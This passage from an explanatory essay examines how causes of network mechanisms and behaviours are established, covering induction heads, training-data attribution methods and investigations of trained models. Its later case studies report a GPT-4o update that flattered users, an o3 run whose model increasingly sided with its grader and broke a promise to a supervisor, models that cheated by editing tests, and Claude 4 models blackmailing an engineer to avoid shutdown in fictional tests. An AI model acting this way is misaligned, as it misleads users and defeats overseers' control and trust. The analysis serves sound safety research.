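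Lifting a temporary penalty after 3,000 steps made syntactic attention form sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. At about 6,000 steps, however, models still under the penalty began to rely on some other strategy. Models penalized well past that point never showed the sharp rise, even though their objective and text were ordinary once the penalty was lifted. So whether the ordinary objective and text produce the mechanism also depends on the network's state when ordinary training begins, and that state depends on its history.

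### The case for induction heads, and what became of it

Olsson and colleagues made the best-known attempt to combine these kinds of evidence in a 2022 study. They gave six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and three of those arguments correspond to rows of the first table.

The first evidence comes from tracking models during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the gap between the models' prediction error at the 50th token of a text and their lower error at the 500th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, then stayed there. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the window, so there was no obvious outside trigger. But Olsson and colleagues gave reasons for caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints for the large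 models, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising. The models might also have learned to combine different layers at that moment, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once.

The second argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from altering training by using an architecture that lets an induction circuit form within a single layer. Each head can blend the previous token's key (the vector that other positions match against) into the current one, in a proportion that the model learns. The change affected one-layer models and also deeper ones, which developed in-context learning earlier than usual. The third argument is ablation, which the paper describes as its strongest evidence but reports only for small models. For large models, the paper rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational.

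Later work has narrowed the conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on tasks in which a prompt gives ten examples and the model must handle an eleventh. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task. Some heads do a little of both, so the researchers removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did a lot. The advantage at later tokens that Olsson and colleagues measured depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Much of the disagreement came from using "in-context learning" to mean both performance on tasks with examples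 and the advantage at later tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training and found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. They speculated that induction heads help the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. A checkpoint record can suggest such an explanation but can't confirm it.

Şahin and colleagues tested it by removing the incentive to copy. They trained models with a billion parameters on the Pile and excluded a token from the training objective whenever it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the context. The repeated text stayed in the model's input. This exclusion affected 31.7% of all tokens.

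At the end of training, the new recipe had cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66%. Models still learned tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same time as under the ordinary recipe. Average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% under the ordinary recipe. When no example in the prompt shared its answer with the question, accuracy was 22.1% under the new recipe and 15.1% under the ordinary one. Function-vector heads also formed. This kind of learning therefore doesn't require many induction heads to appear suddenly, at least in models of this size. A weaker version of the speculation could still be true, because some prefix matching remained.

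### What the altered run shows about origins

The same experiment is also the best evidence in this group about where induction heads come from, because it removes a suspected cause without penalizing the mechanism itself. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Under the new recipe, only one did, and it did so gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads under the new recipe made the matching token *less* likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

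Şahin and colleagues trained a third model to test whether losing a third of the training signal was enough by itself to reduce copying. In this model, the same number of tokens didn't count towards the loss, but they were chosen at random. At step 5,000, the three models differed greatly in how well they repeated random sequences.

| Tokens that don't count | Accuracy at repeating random sequences |
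|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Random tokens | 93.5% |
| Tokens that copying would predict | 13.3% |

The control makes the contrast recipe much more specific, because it shows that the credit for predicting repeated text mattered, not the amount of training signal. The comparison stopped at step 5,000, but the ordinary model had already learned to copy by then.

A single pair of runs like this can be enough to support a singular claim. The main runs share one seed, 1234, and leaving a token out of the objective doesn't change the text or its order. They therefore form a paired-seed experiment with one pair, which can show what the same network would have been like under the other recipe. The network from seed 1234 has twelve strong prefix-matching heads rather than one because its training objective included predicting repeats. If M means "at least one such head", though, M was present in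 both runs, so by the but-for test the change in objective had no effect on M.

The general claim needs more runs, like any estimate of rates across seeds. Şahin and colleagues trained two further seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format, and saw similar patterns. They also got similar results when they compared the two recipes at 2.8 billion parameters. Because the effect is so large, these results make the general claim plausible, but they don't give a rate across seeds.

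Paired runs can also differ in ways that are easy to miss. In a side experiment, Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained models on artificial data before their ordinary training on text, using four initializations and comparing each model with one that started on text directly. For one initialization, the model that had first learned to predict cellular automata (grids that change by simple rules) could complete the "Mary and John" sentence within 5,000 steps, and the model trained only on text could not. This doesn't establish that the artificial data produced the ability in this network, because the researchers also gave that model new random token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) before it moved on to text. The runs therefore differed in their initial embeddings as well as their training data, and the new embeddings could have made the difference. Even without this problem,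 the comparison would support a claim only about the first 5,000 steps, since the other model might have learned the task later.

The effect of a change can also depend on when it happens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment that gave extra weight to tokens that follow the induction pattern, in a different window of training each time. In early windows, the extra weight delayed induction heads or kept them from forming properly. In somewhat later windows it made little difference, and after that, for instance between steps 4,000 and 4,500, it made them form faster. In Eells's terms, the extra weight is a mixed cause of induction heads, and the network's state at the time is the background context that determines the direction of the effect. A researcher who altered training only once, in an early window, could correctly conclude that the extra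 weight hindered induction heads in that window, but would be wrong to conclude that it hinders them in general.

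## Tracing a mechanism to training data

Researchers can test a kind of text they already suspect by altering it and training again, but they can't do this for every document, because a training set may contain billions. *Training-data attribution* estimates how a trained network would differ if its developer had left out some training examples or weighted them differently. Barez and colleagues hope that developers will use it to filter out the data behind an unwanted behavior, and so keep the underlying mechanism from forming in the next model. They also apply the term to searches for training text that matches a model's output word for word. A match suggests memorization, but it doesn't show how the network would differ without that text.

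### The effect of leaving data out

Let f(D, s) be some measurement of the network trained on data D with seed s, such as the prefix-matching score of its strongest head. The effect of a set of examples Z on that network is

effect of Z in seed s = f(D, s) − f(D without Z, s).

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give this as the classical definition of influence, which treats training as if it involved no randomness. Once seeds vary, there is also an average effect,

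average effect of Z = E[f(D, s)] − E[f(D without Z, s)],

where E is the average over seeds.

Let f be 1 if the network contains M and 0 if it doesn't, and let the contrast recipe R′ be R without Z. The average effect is then P(M | R) − P(M | R′), and a general claim is about this difference. The effect in one seed is the but-for test applied to one network, which bears on a singular claim.

Biderman and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that reshuffle the data and retrain, and methods that hold the actual run fixed. The two kinds of method can give different answers because data that comes late in training has more influence on the final model. A document comes early in some reshuffled runs and late in others, but in the actual run it came at one particular step. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often conflate a document's effect across reshuffled runs with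 its effect in the actual run.

Many attribution methods give each example a weight that multiplies its contribution to the training error. A weight of 1 is normal, and a weight of 0 removes the example. These methods use weights to keep all the other examples in their places, as a same-seed comparison requires.

### Datamodels and TRAK

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues estimated average effects by brute force in *Datamodels* (2022). For one test example, the method works as follows:

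1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing, say, half of it.
2. Train a network on each subset and measure its output on the test example.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which training examples were in the subset.

The regression gives every training example a coefficient, which is its score. The predicted output for a new subset is the sum of its members' scores.

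Ilyas and colleagues tested the scores on subsets they hadn't used in the regression. They trained 100 image classifiers on each subset and averaged their outputs, and the predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. This is strong evidence about average effects, but it isn't evidence about any individual classifier, whose output could be far from the average.

The regression may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained networks, but *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) needs only a handful. It approximates each network by a logistic regression, a much simpler model with a known formula for the effect of dropping one training example. On an image task and a language task, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

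Park and colleagues measured accuracy by the *linear datamodeling score*. This is the rank correlation between the predicted outputs and the actual outputs of networks retrained on random subsets, so 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order. It has become the standard test, usually with several seeds per subset because a single retrained network is a noisy guide to the average. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this noise matters. Let λ be the variance in the output that comes from the seed, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With R seeds per subset, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about

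1/√(1 + λ/R).

Their estimates of λ for three common tests imply the following limits.

| Test | λ | Limit with 1 seed | Limit with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For the image classifier, the seed accounts for more than three times as much of the variance as the choice of data. Even a perfect description of how data affects the average network would therefore be a poor guide to individual networks. This is easy to miss because many attribution methods can calculate their scores from a single trained network, so the scores look like facts about that network even when researchers have validated them only against averages over five seeds.

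### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, address the singular question. They point out that people often want to know what an example did to *this* network, while earlier methods predict how a newly trained one would behave on average. They therefore fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that only the weights of the examples can change the result. The method has four steps:

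1. Train the network, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct the whole run.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each final parameter would change the measurement f.
3. Go backward through training one step at a time. At each step, reload the network's state and the batch, and calculate how a tiny change in the weight of each example in the batch would have changed f through that step's update.
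4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

The total for example i, written gᵢ, is the exact derivative of f with respect to that example's weight. The predicted effect of a whole set is the sum

effect of Z in seed s ≈ Σ gᵢ, over all i in Z.

This is an extrapolation, because a derivative describes a tiny reduction in weight and removal takes the weight all the way to 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom validated MAGIC by dropping random sets of examples and retraining with all other random choices unchanged. With 1% of the data dropped, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the share of dropped data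 rose toward 20%. Part of its lead probably comes from testing with one fixed seed, since the earlier methods are designed to predict averages across seeds.

These scores are the best evidence so far that a singular claim about data can be both precise and testable. But the measurement was always the error on a test example, not the strength of an internal mechanism. For a mechanism, f would have to be a graded score, because a yes-or-no classification has no useful derivative. Training must also be *smooth*, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples change the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures aren't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the effect of the earliest data, which is a limitation for mechanisms that form as early as Pythia's previous-token heads.

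Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for large numbers of measurements by sending combinations of them through a single backward pass. A claim about one mechanism may need only one measurement, so compute is less of an obstacle here than in a study of thousands of test examples.

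Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds gives the average effect, but Ilyas and Engstrom note that a method can predict the average effect perfectly and still be wrong about a particular network.

Holding a run fixed becomes ambiguous if the model generates its own training data, as in many kinds of reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one example can then change all the data that comes later, so a researcher has to decide whether those changes are part of the example's effect. Attribution can also be unstable in this setting. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), one attribution method beat chance on a set of responses from a trained model, scoring 0.624 where chance is 0.5. On a fresh set of responses from the same checkpoint, it scored 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

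### How data changes the spread of outcomes

An average effect can hide changes in how much networks differ from one another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the distributions of outcomes with and without a training example. They measure the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

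In a small demonstration, they fitted curves to a few dozen points with many random seeds. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly, but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. They also ranked random sets of training examples by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance, for small networks that predicted the strength of concrete or recognized handwritten digits. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% and 11%, about what chance would give.

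This approach also helps to explain why attribution methods had long seemed unable to predict the effect of removing a single example. In the concrete task, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to 0 for individual runs, but it approached 0.9 when Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of seeds. Removing an example did have an effect, but it was tiny compared with the differences between seeds.

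The average determines the whole distribution if a mechanism is either present or absent, because the rate p fixes the variance at p(1 − p). When M comes in degrees, the distribution can change while the average stays the same. For example, removing a document from the training data might leave the average prefix-matching score at 0.5 but split the networks into a group near 0 and a group near 1.

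All of this still concerns general claims, because two distributions can be identical even though individual seeds have changed places.

### One document and one network

Recipe R produces M in 70 of the 100 seeds. Suppose the team sets the weight of one training document, z, to 0 and retrains with every seed.

| Seeds | M with z | M without z | Effect of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
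| Seed 52 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 69 others | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.70** | **0.70** | **0** |

The average effect of z and its effect on the distribution are both zero, so a perfect version of datamodels, TRAK or distributional attribution would give z a score of zero. That score would be correct for the recipe, but the network from seed 17 contains M and would have lacked it without z.

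It is less clear whether z is a good *explanation* of M in that network. Since tiny changes early in training can redirect a network, z may have mattered only because it slightly changed the parameters. The team can check by restoring z and removing other documents one at a time. If M usually disappears in these runs too, M was fragile in seed 17 and z had no special role. If M disappears only when z is removed, the team has more reason to look at what z contains.

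Attributions vary between seeds. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) removed clusters of training images, retrained image generators without them, and identified the cluster whose removal most affected each generated image. Generators with different seeds agreed on that cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% expected by chance. The study then averaged the effects over seeds and used the averages as the standard for judging attribution methods. These averages are a sensible standard for claims about the training recipe, but they could be wrong about any one generator.

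### Attributing an induction head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied attribution to internal components. They used the four smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 160 million parameters, and looked for the training samples behind induction heads and previous-token heads. For each head, they first found the window of training in which it formed. They then scored every sample in that window, around a million in most cases, with an *influence function*:

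score(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f.

Here f measures how well the head copies in repeated random sequences, and ∇f is the change to the head's parameters that would raise f fastest. L(z) is the model's error on sample z, so −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes those parameters. H describes the curvature of the training error and adjusts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. A sample scores high if training on it pushes the head toward better copying.

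There are two reasons to test such scores before trusting them. The usual derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but these heads form early in training. The formula also covers only the head's own parameters, so an induction head's scores leave out a text's contribution to forming the previous-token head that the induction head relies on.

Chen, Luo and Pan did test them by retraining. They masked the highest-scoring samples, usually about a tenth of those in the window, so they no longer changed the parameters. The heads then formed later or more weakly, while masking random samples made almost no difference. Repeating the high-scoring samples made the heads form sooner. Many of these samples were very repetitive, such as XML files, mathematical markup, and strings of gibberish like "AczgAczgAczg".

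The retraining kept Pythia's original data order and random seeds, so it amounts to a paired-seed experiment with one pair for each model size and type of head. It supports the singular claim that, in these networks, the repetitive samples made the heads form earlier than they otherwise would have. It doesn't support the claim that the heads depended on those samples, because the scores eventually reached similar levels with and without them. Induction heads kept developing even when Chen, Luo and Pan masked a random 95% of the samples in the window. The results fit their conclusion that the heads are a product of the training data as a whole better than their remark that the repetitive samples are "necessary".

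How much the samples mattered also depends on whether M refers to a particular head or to any head. In the 14-million-parameter model, masking changed the induction heads in broadly the same direction. In the largest model, some heads weakened while others strengthened, and the biggest drop in a single head's score was 0.26. The samples mattered a good deal in the largest model if M means "this head copies", but if M means "some head copies", other heads may have compensated.

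The study also has evidence for a general claim about a kind of text rather than particular documents. High-scoring samples from other stages of training worked about as well when the researchers moved them into the window. They also had a language model extract patterns from the smallest model's high-scoring samples and write programs to generate new text from those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10% to 16% at all four model sizes. If the text had no effect, all four scores would still rise by chance one time in 16, so more seeds would help. The ranking of samples was also stable across seeds, although the paper doesn't give the number of seeds in that check.

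The researchers ranked training samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but didn't retrain the models because of the cost. The top samples look plausible, with repeated phrases, tables and lists, but the rankings are untested predictions.

### When other data would have done the same

Even a perfect leave-out estimate measures only dependence, so it misses causes that had a backup. In the earlier example with two data sources, A produced M at step 30,000, and B would have produced it later if A had been missing. If f measures whether M is present in the finished network, the effects are as follows.

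| Data left out | M in the finished network | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 0 |
| B | Present | 0 |
| A and B | Absent | 1 |

A gets the same score as B, although A produced M and B did nothing. Both scores are 0, yet removing A and B together has an effect of 1. Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC all predict the effect of removing a set by adding up individual scores, so their predictions can be badly wrong when data is redundant. The induction heads that survived the masking of most of their data suggest that redundancy is common for useful mechanisms.

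Datamodels do somewhat better here because they use random subsets instead of starting from the full data. Suppose each source is present in half of the subsets, independently of the other. M is always present when A is, and present half the time when A is absent, so A scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, B also scores 0.5. The backup source now has a nonzero score, but the scores still don't show which source produced M in the actual run.

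Measuring earlier in training can separate the effects of A and B. If f is the presence of M at step 50,000, before training on B begins, leaving out A has an effect of 1 and leaving out B has an effect of 0. Attribution therefore works best with a checkpoint record, which shows when M formed and so when to measure it. Measuring early doesn't help if the developer mixed A and B together throughout training.

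## Explaining a model that was trained once

Checkpoint records and attribution scores are most convincing when someone also retrains the network, but laboratories typically train their largest models only once. If users notice that such a model flatters them or keeps mentioning goblins, they want to know what made *this* model do it, and there is no second run to test the answer.

The laboratories' own explanations are mostly about behavior. The same reasoning applies with a behavior in place of M, although different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

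### Evidence from the case itself

Courts and physicists often draw causal conclusions about a single event that nobody can repeat. In *Single Case Causes*, Cartwright lists the kinds of evidence they use. In the example, someone swallows poison, realizes the mistake and takes a strong emetic, a drug that causes vomiting. The person vomits violently and never develops serious symptoms. The table lists the evidence that the emetic was responsible and possible equivalents for the claim that a new data stage produced M in one network.

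| Kind of evidence | The emetic | The new data stage |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination of alternatives | Few people survive this poison, and the person had no antidote and no built-up tolerance. | Nothing else in training changed at that time, and M doesn't form without some such change. |
| Character of the effect | The person suffers only what the remaining poison would cause, and at the right time. | M forms soon after the data arrives and is about as strong as that amount of data would make it. |
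| Symptoms of the cause at work | There is a lot of poison in the vomit. | M responds to a formatting quirk found only in the new data. |
| Supporting factors | The person took the emetic before absorbing much poison. | The earlier head that M relies on had already formed. |
| Intermediate steps | The person vomited. | A weak version of M appeared first, on text like the new data. |

The list suits a model that nobody will retrain, because using it doesn't require knowing what would have happened without the cause. It does require some idea of how the cause would work, and Cartwright says the strategy is no use to people who have none.

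The kinds of evidence also differ in strength. Eliminating every alternative settles whether the cause produced the effect. A symptom settles this only if it occurs when the cause produced the effect and never otherwise. Intermediate steps can't settle it, because something else may have caused them or may have intervened after the last one. Cartwright therefore adds a sixth kind, evidence that each step produced the next. Baherwani and colleagues' transplants are evidence of this kind, because they showed that the new attention patterns were enough to produce the ability.

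Cartwright also treats supporting factors as decisive, because a cause with everything it needs will produce its effect. This standard seems too lenient for training. In the example with two data sources, source B had everything it needed to induce M, but M had already formed. Under Cartwright's definition of a singular cause, two factors can both be causes if each was sufficient. Someone who wants to know which source M came from should add "M had not already formed" to the supporting factors.

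The character of the effect is easy to overrate, because effects can resemble things that didn't cause them. In the paper on the Ratman, a patient of Freud's, Cartwright discusses Grünbaum's complaint that psychoanalysts relied on such resemblances. In one of Grünbaum's examples, Agnes dreams of a house exactly like Frank Lloyd Wright's Fallingwater just after seeing it for the first time. In the other, Grünbaum dreams of a house after passing many houses, as he does every day. Both dreams resemble something from the day before, but only Agnes's visit made the dream more likely. An induction head resembles every repetitive document in the training data, so resemblance alone is no reason to single out one of them as its cause.

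### Woodward's method of elimination

In *Supervenience and Singular Causal Statements*, Woodward (1990) makes elimination the main method for establishing singular causal claims. An investigator first shows that c is a possible cause of e, meaning that events like c have a stable tendency to produce events like e in a range of circumstances. The investigator then rules out the other possible causes.

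Woodward argues that causal laws and the non-causal facts of a case don't always determine what caused what. If that is right, even a precisely measured probability can't replace ruling out other possible causes. Woodward is therefore skeptical of Sober's Connecting Principle, under which the strength of a general causal claim determines how well the corresponding singular claim is supported.

Ruling out an alternative doesn't require certainty. In an example Woodward adapts from Paul Humphreys, someone puts a container of water in a refrigeration unit and the water freezes. According to physics, the water could have frozen spontaneously, but the chance of that is so small that we may dismiss it and attribute the freezing to the refrigeration.

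One objection is that nobody can list all the alternatives. The water example works because physics gives a short list and a tiny probability for the rival hypothesis. For a trained network, the list includes every part of the recipe, every document, their interactions, and the seed. The rival hypothesis also need not be improbable. In the 100-seed example, M appears in 40 of 100 runs without R, so nobody could dismiss the possibility that M would have formed without R.

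Elimination is more promising when a laboratory has two versions of a model that differ in a few recorded ways. The candidate explanations are then those differences, their combinations, and chance.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave a single cause, too much focus on "short-term feedback".

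Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

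The best evidence is that the behavior arrived with the update, so some difference between the two versions caused it. Ratings are also a possible cause in Woodward's sense, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The weakening of the main signal would be an intermediate step, but OpenAI states it as a belief and gives no measurement. OpenAI also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence of a broad effect.

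The account doesn't rule out any of the changes as a cause. Withdrawing the update removed all of them at once, along with any chance effects of the new round of training. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings signal. The earlier tests of individual changes don't help much either, because OpenAI's deployment process didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy.

Even good tests of individual changes could have misled OpenAI if the changes worked in combination. Suppose there were three changes, and any two of them were enough to make the model sycophantic. A model with only one change would not be sycophantic, so testing each change alone would make all three look harmless. Removing one change from the full update would also make them look harmless, because the remaining two would still make the model sycophantic. Finding the pattern would require testing more of the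 2³ = 8 possible versions than either method covers by itself. Under Halpern's definition, each change in this example is part of a cause.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a later investigation, produced much better evidence. It explains why a series of OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

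The investigators first looked at where the word occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI took this as evidence against the hypothesis that the model was just following an internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. But the clustering doesn't yet show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy personality came with written instructions that asked for playful language, and these alone might have produced the mentions.

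OpenAI then examined the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and an automated grader scores them. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is strong evidence that a supporting factor was present, since a reward can teach a model to use a word only if answers with the word tend to score higher.

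OpenAI still had to explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. It tracked mentions during training, found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and concluded that the habit had spread to ordinary conversations. Such a spread would be an expected intermediate step if the reward was responsible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because mentions would also have risen in both settings if something else in training had favored creature words everywhere. A run without the Nerdy reward could distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run.

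Two later events don't test this explanation. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this only changed the instructions the model received and left what it had learned unchanged. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it made both changes at once, and the account gives no rates from before and after.

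GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with creature words. OpenAI suggests a loop in which one model's rewarded answers become later training data. So the fine-tuning data may be the nearer cause for GPT-5.5, and the reward a more distant one.

The Nerdy reward very probably contributed to the habit, since it favored the relevant words and the habit was strongest where the reward applied. It is still unknown how much of the habit would have appeared without the reward.

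### Four stages of one o3 run

Both of these investigations began after users noticed something odd. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead tested a prediction. They suspected that reinforcement learning makes models care about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They call this *reward-seeking*, and they measured it at four checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

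A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the checkpoint on these documents, so that it came to believe them.
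3. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured whose preference the code followed.

This took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader from the early to the late checkpoints. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, little changed. This comparison helps control for the possibility that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better, which should have made them more responsive to every authority.

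Another test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

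The study supports the singular claim that continuing this run past the early checkpoint made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. No second run is needed for comparison, because the early checkpoint is what the network would have been if OpenAI had stopped training there. The study doesn't identify which tasks or graders were responsible. To find that out, someone would have to branch from the early checkpoint and continue training with different tasks or graders.

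The general claim that reinforcement learning tends to increase reward-seeking has much less support, because the sample for that claim is one training run. Each point in the main comparison summarizes about 25,000 responses, and Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the gap with the grader grew at 1.000. But those responses all come from the same few checkpoints, so they reduce the uncertainty about this run but don't show how much another run might differ. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they think the result is indicative.

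Their margins of error may also be too narrow for the o3 run, because they fine-tuned one model per setting and calculated the margins from its responses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran a single fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the usually reported sampling variance. Averaging over several styles and pairs of authorities reduces this problem for the coding results. The promise test is more vulnerable to it, but a gap that grows from 16 points to 78 is unlikely to be noise.

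Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Compared with the original models, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. These runs make the general claim more plausible, but both rewarded cheating, so they are better evidence about training that does so than about reinforcement learning as such.

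### Comparing ways to train Claude

Researchers at Anthropic instead varied the training. In fictional tests, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged the behavior by accident. The behavior might have carried over from other parts of training, such as capabilities training. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

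They gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional training on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test scenario.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

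The advice dataset was 28 times smaller than the large set of examples and much less like the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

This design compares recipes, so it can support general claims. But Kutasov and colleagues give one rate per dataset and don't describe repeating the training with other seeds, so a drop from 22% to 15% could be partly chance. The drop to about 1% is harder to attribute to chance, especially since two quite different datasets produced it. The researchers also repeated some comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 examples and got similar results.

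Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. The success of a fix doesn't show what caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. More specific findings are better evidence for their conclusion. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, while the blackmail happened in tasks with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training made misbehavior fall faster, even though the model never needed the tools. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had attached good behavior mainly to the character of Claude.

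Their case against the other two explanations is less convincing. They continued training four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, saw its behavior improve, and counted this as evidence against both explanations. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is evidence against the idea that harmlessness training caused the blackmail and hardly tests whether training for capabilities did.

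The general result does not by itself show why a later model behaves as it does. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests. But Anthropic also changed much else between the two generations, including its training tasks and rewards, so the methods may not be the reason for that score. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at different scales. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, separate work on automating this kind of training, notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

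One also can't calculate a probability of necessity from the table, because the 22% and 1% are shares of a network's responses, and calculating bounds on that probability requires shares of training runs. Only repeated runs would distinguish a recipe that makes every network misbehave 22% of the time from one that makes one network in five misbehave constantly, since the two could produce similar averages.

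The general result does provide a set of expectations, which Cartwright's kinds of evidence require. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic applies a promising method to a large run and watches for the expected improvement. If the improvement comes at the expected stage and is about the expected size, the method is more likely to be working in that model.

### What can stand in for a second run

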